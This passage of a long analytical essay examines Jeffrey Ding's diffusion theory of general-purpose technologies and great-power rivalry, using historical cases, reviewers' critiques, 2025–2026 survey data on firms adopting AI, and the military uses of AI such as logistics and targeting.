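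The smartphone is harder to classify. People in almost every job carry one, its cameras and processors have improved year after year, and it led to ride-hailing and mobile payments, so it seems to qualify as a general-purpose technology. But it is also a small computer with a radio, and one could treat it as a late stage in the spread of computers. In a 2024 interview on The New Bazaar, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding suggests asking which technology transforms the other. He says advances in AI are changing electric vehicles but not the other way around, so AI is more general. This test separates computers and smartphones less neatly, because computing made the smartphone possible and smartphone sales then helped pay for better chips for every kind of computer. Whether the smartphone counts as a separate general-purpose technology depends on where one draws the boundary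 around a technology, which historians usually do in hindsight.

### Why the gains come late

Ding's main example of a slow conversion is the factory's move from steam to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts connected the shaft to the machines. The shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working, and owners placed their machines where the belts could reach them, so the machines often weren't arranged in the order the work was done.

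Factory owners first adopted electricity by replacing the steam engine with a single electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts, which brought little improvement. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines to suit the work and switch off idle ones. But that meant buying new machines, changing or replacing the building, finding engineers who could plan the new layout, and teaching everyone new routines. An owner with a sound steam engine had good reason to wait. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dates the electrical generator to 1871 and notes that industry did not electrify widely until decades later.

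Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains showed up in the statistics in the 1990s. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, recalls Solow's remark in a roundtable of reviews in *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). He adds that, according to the economist Zvi Griliches, a new technology can take a generation to reach its best use even within one sector.

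A long delay between a technology's invention and its widespread use reduces the inventor's advantage. If a technology takes thirty years to change how most people work, a rival that copies it after three years has lost little, and may still be the first to use it widely if it reorganises its factories and offices sooner.

### Two theories of technology and power

Leading-sector theory is the older account of how technology makes a country powerful. A breakthrough creates a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the nineteenth. A country that dominates innovation in these industries early earns monopoly profits, because competitors can't yet make the goods as well or as cheaply, and these profits help it become the economic leader. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), another review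 of Ding's book, Drezner once described the rise of past hegemons in this way. In the roundtable, he agrees with Ding that scholars have given leading sectors too much attention.

Ding's alternative, which he calls diffusion theory, can be set out as a chain of premises:

1. A country becomes the leading economy by raising its productivity across the board for a long time, and a few very profitable industries aren't enough to do this.
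2. General-purpose technologies bring the largest gains in productivity, because almost every sector can use them.
3. Most of these gains arrive only after users have reorganised their work, which takes decades.
4. No country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI, so every state near the frontier can get hold of the main inventions.
5. What separates these states is therefore how quickly and widely they adopt the technology.
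6. Adoption depends heavily on how many people have the engineering skill to fit the technology to particular uses, and so on a country's education and training.

It follows that, among states near the frontier, the one that spreads engineering skill most widely should pull ahead. Ding limits the argument to these states and doesn't claim that a country can ignore research and rely on copying.

The two theories differ most sharply on whether one country can monopolize a general-purpose technology. If a country could keep one to itself for decades, its rivals' skill at adoption would be of little use. Ding's focus on engineers is more a matter of emphasis. In his New Bazaar interview, he acknowledges that many things affect diffusion and says he concentrates on skills because they feed into the others, including technology policy and patent systems. Engineering disciplines also turn scattered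 know-how into standard methods that firms can apply without brilliant inventors. Ding writes in his book that when a country needs wide adoption, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most".

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the gains arise? | In a few new industries | In most sectors of the economy |
| When do they arrive? | Soon after the breakthrough | Gradually, over decades |
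| What should a state try to do? | Innovate first and keep rivals out | Adopt faster and more widely than rivals |
| Which institutions matter? | Advanced research, star scientists, close ties among firms in key industries | Education and training that reach large numbers of ordinary engineers |

### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding (2021) compared the theories across three industrial revolutions in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis that became the book. For each revolution, he examined when productivity grew, in which sectors, and which country had the institutions that each theory emphasizes.

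Britain overtook France and the Netherlands during the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's review, British industrial output and total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) began to rise steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame had made cotton production surge. Textiles also accounted for only a small part of the later growth, as Wellisz notes. Both findings count against leading-sector theory, under which the boost should have come quickly and mainly from cotton. Ding attributes more of the growth to the spread of machinery and the factory system through many industries.

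He also thinks Britain's advantage was that more of its ordinary workers understood applied mechanics. It had no great advantage in inventors, since France was producing many of the major breakthroughs. Some British workers learned mechanics at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, and Drezner notes that associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs.

In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States became the productivity leader, although leading-sector theory would have favoured Germany. Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, and American universities sent their best chemistry students there for doctorates. Both countries gained on Britain. Ding's explanation of the American lead centres on machine tools and interchangeable parts, which are made so precisely that any one of them fits any copy of the product. A factory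 that uses them doesn't need a craftsman to file each piece to fit, and the method works for guns, sewing machines and bicycles alike. American colleges trained many more of the mechanical engineers who could introduce it. Ding makes a similar argument even about chemicals. As Wei and Solingen summarise him, the United States gained more by spreading basic chemical processes across many industries than Germany did from its star scientists.

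The American case is harder to interpret than the British one because the United States had a much larger population than Germany and an enormous home market, which would have helped it to mass-produce goods whichever theory is right.

Japan is Ding's most useful case because many commentators expected it to overtake the United States, and it never did. According to Ding, Japanese productivity was once about 30% of the American level and later came within about 5% of it. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, but the country's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

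The pattern of that slowdown across sectors supports diffusion theory. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding reports that Japan's total factor productivity kept pace with America's in the sectors that produced information technology, but fell far behind in the sectors that used it heavily. Japan's service industries were slow to adopt computers. He attributes this partly to training. Japan's education ministry tried to direct software engineering courses centrally and built up a few centres of excellence, while American universities set their own courses and spread computer science widely.

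A supporter of leading-sector theory could reply that the United States still won the most important industries. Microsoft's operating systems and Intel's processors dominated personal computing, an objection Ding's thesis discusses under the name "Wintelism". Japan's share and property prices also collapsed at the start of the 1990s, which would have slowed its economy regardless of how well its offices used computers. The difference between the sectors that made information technology and those that used it is harder to explain by a financial crash alone, and is the best piece of evidence in the three cases.

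Ding also tested part of his argument statistically. He examined whether, across a range of countries and not only great powers, those with better training in software engineering went on to use computers more. Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence as support for the theory, and Wei and Solingen describe the statistical chapter as a check on whether the historical findings generalise. The test covers the link between skills and adoption for one technology, but not the link between adoption and world leadership, which would be hard to test because few countries ever compete for first place. Causation could also run both ways, since a country that uses computers widely has more reason to train programmers.

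### What Ding infers about AI

Ding thinks that AI is likely to be the next general-purpose technology because its methods keep improving and people are using it for an increasingly wide range of tasks. He also notes that inventors who cite machine-learning patents work in a much wider range of fields than those who cite biotechnology patents, which suggests that more kinds of inventors are building on machine learning. Even so, he warns against too much confidence. Twenty or twenty-five years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy, and it hasn't done so yet.

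If AI is a general-purpose technology, Ding's history implies that its effects on national power will take decades and will depend on how well each country spreads it. He judges the United States better placed than China. As Wei and Solingen summarise the book, China does well on research spending, scientific publications and patents, the measures that leading-sector theory emphasises. It does worse on software engineering training, companies' use of software, and the absorption of information technology generally. On this view, China is weaker at diffusion than at invention, so people who judge it by its research overestimate it.

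Ding traces the weakness partly to how the Chinese government works. Central direction can spread a technology like high-speed rail, where the state chooses the routes and pays for them. But a general-purpose technology has to reach millions of small and medium-sized firms, and each has to find its own use for it. Ding therefore expects China to adopt AI less effectively the more it relies on development led by the Communist Party. He compares China with the Soviet Union, which could pioneer inventions but lacked the market institutions to spread them quickly. He also criticises China's attempt to establish an AI major across its whole university system. An American university can open a separate school of AI, add AI to its computer science courses or do neither.

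These claims are inferred from institutions. Surveys of how many firms use AI test them more directly. The claims also rest on a doubtful comparison with Japan. China's government can be clumsy, but it has invested heavily in education and infrastructure to support broad diffusion. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, reads Ding as leaving open whether that will be enough.

Ding's policy advice is more controversial than his forecast. He thinks American export controls on advanced chips follow from the leading-sector idea that a country leads by monopolising innovation, and that the government should put more effort into AI adoption at home. He also wants the United States to stay open to foreign students and ideas, because even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from innovations that originate abroad.

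Ding's criticism of export controls is only partly convincing. Countries need chips to use AI as well as to develop it, so the controls also slow its diffusion in China, and someone who accepts his whole theory could support them for that reason. His better argument is that officials who spend their time preventing leaks may neglect schools, training and small firms.

### The Asia Policy roundtable

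The roundtable reviewers mostly accept that diffusion has mattered in the past. Their objections concern how the theory can be used, and some are serious.

Drezner's main complaint is that the theory works only in retrospect. If nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will prove general-purpose, he writes, governments can't use the finding that such technologies matter more than leading sectors. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, a country might need quite different institutions to spread it. Ding replies that early identification is difficult but not hopeless. He cites the economist Sergio Petralia, who finds patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts the technological classes they belong to. A method like this can show that inventors in many fields are interested in a technology, but not that their inventions will raise productivity, which is what the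 nanotechnology forecasts got wrong.

Drezner also doubts that any government could act on advice that takes decades to pay off, since a leader who expands technical training today bears the cost while a successor several elections later gets the credit. Ding replies that governments sometimes do make such investments, and cites the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act, provided the government carries them out in full. He adds that leaders can learn from scholarship what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he says his job was to explain how technological revolutions affect great powers, and that acting on the explanation is the job of policymakers.

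Several reviewers found too little politics in Ding's book. Drezner notes that adoption creates winners and losers, and that Ding says little about how governments handle them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen go further and ask what happens when a government deliberately blocks a technology, as they think the Trump administration and Congress have done with renewable energy. They also want to know in advance which kinds of training and which links between universities and industry will work. Otherwise, a country's institutions can be judged good only after a technology has spread there.

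Ding concedes much of this. The institutions have varied widely, from the evening lectures of the mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, and he says that only their function has stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills. He also sees a political problem, because the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many people who have little reason to lobby for it, while support for one favoured industry creates a small group of winners who will lobby to keep it. These are good suggestions for further research, but a government can't use them to check its institutions before the results are in. Seow raises a related problem of measurement, since officials have to decide what counts as successful adoption, and technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy and oversold up close. A ministry could report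 that thousands of offices have installed an AI system when hardly anyone uses it.

David Kang, a scholar of international relations, challenges the use of Japan as a lesson for China. He argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, because it had far fewer people and would have needed an impossibly high output per person. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, which Kang blames mainly on politics and culture. He thinks an unwillingness to reform explains this stagnation better than slow computerisation does. China has four times the American population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

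Ding argues that power depends on both size and efficiency, since a large poor country has to spend much of its output on feeding and policing its own people. By his figures, Japan in the early 1990s reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output, while China's total today is about 65%. The two Japanese figures must use different prices, because a country with about half the American population and 85% of American output per person would have roughly 43% of total American output, not 71%. Ding's claim that Japan once came closer to the United States than China has so far is therefore better supported for efficiency than for size.

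Kang's point also holds in a weaker form if one measures power as Beckley does, by multiplying total output by output per person. With four times the American population, China would draw level once its output per person reached half the American figure, rather than the quarter needed to match American total output. Japan, with half the American population, would have had to exceed American output per person by about 40%. So China has further to go than Japan did at its peak, but its target is much more attainable. Kang also notes that, according to Ding's own book, gains in total factor productivity produced 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Ding answers this only by saying that China is still a long way behind in efficiency, and doesn't explain why a country that has improved its efficiency so much should now find diffusion especially hard.

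### Can three cases support a forecast?

In a podcast interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book examines how technology helped Britain become the economic leader, if technology was in fact the driving force. He said it doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power. Likewise, any forecast based on the book applies only if technology decides the contest between the United States and China, and a war or a financial crisis could decide it instead.

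By some counts history contains only three industrial revolutions, so Ding's three cases may be all there are. But many explanations fit so few cases. Britain came out ahead in one and the United States in two, so every winner was also an English-speaking country with plenty of coal. Diffusion is a better explanation than coal because Ding checks the steps between new technology and national power. He finds that productivity rose late and across many sectors, and that the winners trained more engineers. These findings support his theory more than the fact that it fits all three outcomes.

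But they depend on choosing the right technologies to follow, and Ding's thesis shows how difficult that is. Its chapter on Britain lists iron and steam power as both candidate leading sectors and candidate general-purpose technologies. The thesis bases much of its argument on the spread of iron, while reviewers of the later book stress machinery and factories. All of these spread widely, but even a scrupulous researcher who can choose among several technologies in hindsight is more likely to find one that fits.

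The cases are much stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for a forecast about AI. If dominating the newest industries were enough, Japan should have become the economic leader. That exception casts doubt on the theory, and on the assumption that the country with the best AI companies will automatically lead the world. Predicting that the best adopter of AI will win also requires assuming that AI will spread as electricity and computers did.

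That assumption is questionable because AI may do some of the work needed to adopt it. AI systems can already write software, including software that connects AI to a company's existing records, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unlike its predecessors for this kind of reason, but Ding's reply in the roundtable doesn't address this question. In The New Bazaar interview, he accepts that AI might help build better AI, but he expects that people will still have to deploy and monitor the systems and that organisations will still have to adapt. He also accepts that adopting AI may require skills outside engineering, such as clear communication.

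If AI can supply much of the engineering skill, a country's lead in training engineers will matter less and its supply of compute will matter more. Delays in adoption would probably shrink but not disappear. Factory owners were slow to switch from steam to electricity partly because their existing buildings and engines still worked, and no number of engineers would have changed that. Even if a hospital could get new record-keeping software written in a week, it would still have to decide who is responsible for the software's mistakes and persuade staff to give up a system they know.

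## How fast AI is spreading through economies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform economies over decades, however quickly the models improve. They made the case in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and have defended it since in a newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity, and by "normal" they mean that its effects, however large, depend on people and institutions changing their ways, as with earlier technologies. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in the newsletter, they acknowledge Ding's influence. If they are right, a country a year behind in models has plenty of time to overtake the leader in using AI.

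### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces a general method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the product. In adaptation, organisations rearrange their work, and sometimes legislatures change the law, to get the full benefit.

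Every stage has its own obstacles, and Narayanan lists several in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers crowd into the same few ideas. Companies struggle to turn a capable model into a reliable product. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work. Users need time to learn, and organisations need time to change. Slow adoption can also delay invention, because systems can learn some skills only through real-world use. Narayanan gives this as one reason self-driving cars took decades.

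The later stages set the pace because a capability brings no benefit until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI does well, so the remaining delays often have other causes, such as regulation. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

On this view, news about models is little evidence of how fast AI will change the economy. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange, because they don't think a disappointing model supports their thesis or a breakthrough undermines it. Their position is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, and they admit that many readers find its core almost tautological. Their claim that the change will take decades is easier to test.

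Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics are the members of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model can't make a patient recover faster in a clinical trial. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

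The two teams later published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to speed up sharply around the time AI systems automate AI research. Slow adoption before then wouldn't prove that team wrong, so today's adoption figures are a better test of Ding's timetable than of theirs.

### How many firms use AI

The most careful American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which represents all American businesses with employees, except farms, and provides new data every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). EIG, an American policy research organisation, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. At that pace, the share would double about every 18 months.

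In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The old question left out, for example, a bakery that only used a chatbot to write advertisements. After the change, the share of businesses reporting AI use jumped to 17.3%. Joined together, the old and new figures appear to show more growth in two months than in the previous twenty. Poleg charts them separately in *Old/New* and warns against reading the jump as pure growth in adoption.

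Growth since then has been modest. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share rose among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. If the overall share had kept doubling every 18 months, it would have reached about 22% by May.

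According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 22% expected to be using it within six months. Firms' earlier plans had been accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that.

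The share of firms using AI understates how much of the economy it has reached, because most firms are small. In the same working paper, the share is 32% rather than 18% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

The consulting firm McKinsey reports far higher AI use than the Census Bureau does. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between May 4 and June 8. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. But 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, whereas the Census Bureau's sample includes very small businesses. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world output, which doesn't correct for firm size.

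| Who counts as using AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using it to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms using it in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same question, with each firm counted by its employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | December 2025 to May 2026 | 37% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's worldwide survey | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

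McKinsey's survey is more useful for tracking year-to-year changes. The share of large organisations scaling up AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

AI is reaching firms quickly by historical standards. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the productivity gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

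AI has a limited effect on productivity as long as people use it for few of their working hours. According to Narayanan's 2025 slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, it saves between 0.125% and 0.875% of all work time, which matches the rise in labour productivity that he gives. The share of hours has probably risen since.

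### From use to output

Wider use has not yet led more companies to report higher profits. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant, a share that was also unchanged. Yet 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity.

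Some of the difference may come from people overrating their own improvement. But AI can also add to the economy without raising profits. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return in half the time, competition may lower the price, so customers gain and the firms earn no more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worse possibility, in which competing law firms use AI to overwhelm each other with documents and society gains nothing. Profits could stay flat in both cases, so profit surveys can't distinguish them.

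Nearly three-quarters of the most successful firms in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the others. Factory owners similarly gained most from electricity after they rearranged their machines. However, only 92 respondents were in the successful group, and profitable companies can also more easily afford a redesign.

Software development gives a more direct measure of output. AI is unusually good at writing code, and few regulations restrict its use there, so the gains should appear early. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents increased the number of lines of code they wrote eightfold but the amount of software they released by only 30%.

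Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing a developer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI speeds up the building. They cite earlier research in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding takes a share *s* of the time, making it instant can raise output to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level, a gain of 10% if the share is 9% and about 156% if it is 61%. Output would rise by 30% if coding had taken 23% of the time and now took none. In practice, developers also spend time supervising the agents, and in another dataset they kept only 44% of the code that agents produced.

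Releases are an imperfect measure of output. Each release may contain more improvements than before, and a count of public releases may leave out software that companies write for their own use. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor think better models won't remove the remaining delays, because people will still have to decide what they want and take responsibility for the result. They present this partly as a choice, since laws and professional norms can keep humans accountable. Governments could choose differently. A state that let AI agents change its software without human review would move faster than a cautious rival and would probably suffer more failures. If those failures turned out to be rare or minor, the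 cautious state would face pressure to relax its rules.

### Consumers, revenue and instant delivery

People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often point to consumer use, since ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. AI companies' revenue has also grown much faster than the share of firms using AI. And a new AI model can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release, whereas electricity required new wires and motors.

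Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a technology is different from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also object to comparing ChatGPT's early growth with Instagram's, because Instagram became useful only as people's friends joined. ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. They conclude that instant delivery has made diffusion only slightly faster, and that the change feels dramatic because people must decide whether to use a new feature as soon as they hear about it.

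The example of thinking models also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. They acknowledge that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which made ChatGPT choose the right kind of model automatically. A badly designed menu had caused part of what looked like slow learning by users, and OpenAI fixed it for everyone at once. A manufacturer of electric motors could not have rearranged its customers' factories overnight. An AI company can remove some obstacles to adoption this way, but it cannot change a hospital's procedures.

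Revenue is better evidence than user counts, because customers have to decide that a product is worth paying for. Revenue can also grow rapidly while the share of firms using AI grows slowly. A company that moves from a few chatbot subscriptions to coding agents may pay many times as much, but the Census Bureau still counts it as one user. Michael Chui, who co-wrote McKinsey's report, writes that companies' use of tokens, the small units of text that models process, has risen faster than the price per token has fallen. In the survey, 28% of respondents said that AI took more than a tenth of their organisation's technology budget. The Census figures therefore understate how fast AI is spreading within firms that already use it.

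But AI raises a company's productivity only if the company gains more from it than it spends, and many buyers can't yet show that they do. One in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, although 60% still expected it to invest more over the next year. Companies may be right to invest before the profits arrive, but they have already overestimated how quickly AI would change them. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

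### Signs of slow and fast diffusion

The share of firms using AI would probably rise whether AI was spreading slowly or quickly, so it isn't enough on its own to determine which is happening. Other patterns are better evidence.

| What to watch | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | They trail large ones for a decade or more | They catch up within a few years |
| Working hours | AI's share rises gradually | AI takes part in a large share of work within a few years |
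| Firms that keep their old routines | They gain little | They gain almost as much as firms that redesign their work |
| Software | Releases lag far behind the amount of code | Releases catch up |
| Productivity growth | It speeds up mainly in the technology industry | It speeds up in hospitals, shops and construction too |

In 2026 the evidence on small firms, old routines and software mostly fits slow diffusion, but it covers only a year or two, during which the models changed a good deal. Companies also spent more on agents in that period, which could be the start of much wider use. Productivity growth would be the most convincing evidence, but if AI followed the path of computers, productivity gains would look disappointing now and become important only later.

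### The United States and China

Slow adoption of AI in the United States is a relative weakness only if China adopts it faster. Ding expects China to adopt it more slowly, while the Chinese government hopes to speed up adoption with its AI Plus plan. The surveys discussed above can't show which country is adopting AI faster, because the Census Bureau covers only American firms and McKinsey doesn't publish separate results for China.

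A careless comparison could easily give the wrong answer. If a Chinese survey found 25% of firms using AI, China would seem to be ahead of the United States by the 18% figure but behind by the 32% figure, though both describe the same American firms in the same months. A fair comparison would ask firms of every size in both countries the same question and measure hours of use as well. It would then compare productivity in the sectors that use AI, since that is where Japan fell behind during the spread of computers.

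The United States leads in AI models and has the largest share of the world's compute, yet about four in five of its firms told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they weren't using AI. A rival with slightly weaker models could therefore still get ahead in adoption.

A shortage of compute could still limit how far AI spreads in China. China has only a small share of the world's compute, and AI agents use far more of it than a chatbot that answers an occasional question. More firms might use AI in China than in the United States while doing less work with it. Comparing the two countries therefore requires knowing how many firms use AI, how much compute they use and what they produce with it.

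## AI as a military tool

Armed forces adopt new technology much as firms do, by fitting it into an organisation that already has routines, equipment and people with careers to protect. Many scholars of military innovation therefore expect AI to serve the usual military purposes, such as finding the enemy and keeping troops supplied. They expect the force that adapts its organisation and methods most to gain the most from AI.

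### An enabler

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) is the best-known statement of the view that AI is a general-purpose technology. A missile or a submarine has a narrow purpose, whereas AI, like electricity or the combustion engine, can become part of almost any machine or procedure. It can steer a vehicle without a human pilot, interpret information, or help commanders coordinate a battle. An algorithm that tags holiday photographs does much the same job as one that searches drone footage for trucks.

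Having the technology therefore matters less than reorganising around it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany won the Battle of France because it combined them better.

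Horowitz uses adoption capacity theory to predict which militaries will adopt an innovation. He argues that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive, has no civilian use or threatens the highest-status officers. An air force run by fighter pilots, for example, has been hesitant about drones. He expected little resistance to Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video, because it did not threaten high-status officers.

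He left open who would gain. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If the most useful systems come from secret military research, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders could keep their advantage longer. He was writing about narrow AI, systems built for one task, and today's models are much broader. But armed forces have so far mostly used them as parts of larger systems, as one would expect of an enabler.

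### What electricity did for armies and navies

In *Engines of Power* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Ding and Dafoe used military history to test the comparison between AI and electricity. They argue that a general-purpose technology produces a "general-purpose military transformation". Unlike the arrival of a new weapon, this transformation improves many military activities at once, raises the productivity of the industry that supplies the armed forces, and takes decades to have its largest effects.

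In the late nineteenth century many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a ray that could kill whole armies. Armed forces instead used it for searchlights to guard harbours at night, instruments to aim and fire a battleship's guns together, and the telegraph and radio to connect commanders with distant units. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who led efforts to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

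Electricity probably mattered as much in the factory as at the front. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Cheap power helped make this output possible.

Militaries took a long time to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a normal part of operations, partly because captains disliked a device that let superiors on land give them orders.

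Ding and Dafoe also disagree that commercially driven technology levels the balance of power. A military can buy dynamos without learning to use electricity well, and they expect the advantage to go to forces that can draw on strong civilian industry. Their main example is Russia. Its navy pioneered radio jamming against the Japanese in 1904, and its army sponsored research and trained scientists. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported critical components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted the Russians' marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

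Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole gap. To check, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which aren't a general-purpose technology, and found that Russia came much closer to Britain there. This helps their case only a little, because it covers one pair of countries and because Russian submarines relied on German engines, so the weakness of Russian industry affected them too.

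If AI's military effects take as long to develop as electricity's did, the largest will arrive around the 2050s. The theory is also more informative about the gap between great powers and other countries than about the gap between the United States and China, since both have large AI industries.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier. By prediction they mean using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. A decision also needs data, a judgement about what is worth doing, and an action. They therefore argue that easier prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and both are often in short supply in war.

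An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (a machine may hit the wrong target) |
| Difficult judgements | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

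They also expect opponents to adapt. An enemy who can't match an AI system has good reason to corrupt its data, to fight in ways the system wasn't built for, or to attack the public's belief that the war is right. So they predict long, inconclusive wars, while others expect rapid robotic ones.

Both works predate the use of large language models in military headquarters. These models can propose a whole plan of attack, which looks much like judgement. The commander still has to decide whether the plan serves the purpose of the war, but an officer short of time may simply accept it. The argument gives good reasons to think human judgement will be more valuable, but armed forces may not supply more of it.

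### Logistics

Logistics is the most promising area for automation, because armed forces keep records of parts, fuel and shipments, and everyone agrees that supplies should arrive on time. A model trained on maintenance records can estimate which engines are likely to fail next month, so a base can order parts in advance.

Supply forecasting is harder in war because units consume supplies at rates that peacetime records don't show, and the enemy destroys depots and bridges. Physical stocks also limit what forecasting can achieve, since predicting when an air-defense battery will run out of interceptors doesn't provide more of them.

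Public evidence from 2026 is thin. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that Maven is transforming logistics as well as targeting, but the figures American officials have publicised most from the war with Iran are counts of targets. Outsiders could easily overlook better logistics, just as electric ammunition hoists attracted little public excitement in 1900.

An opponent can copy supply-forecasting software fairly easily, since retailers and airlines need similar tools, but it can't copy years of well-kept records or a supply corps that trusts the forecasts. Buying commercial software can also be difficult for a military. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract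 rules, which he considers among the largest obstacles. A rival with simpler purchasing rules could get more out of the same products.

### Finding targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to search drone video, and Google was its first AI contractor. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Google let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested, and the software company Palantir later became the main contractor. By 2026 the Maven Smart System combined satellite images, other sensor data and information about troop positions, and users could query the system in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude.

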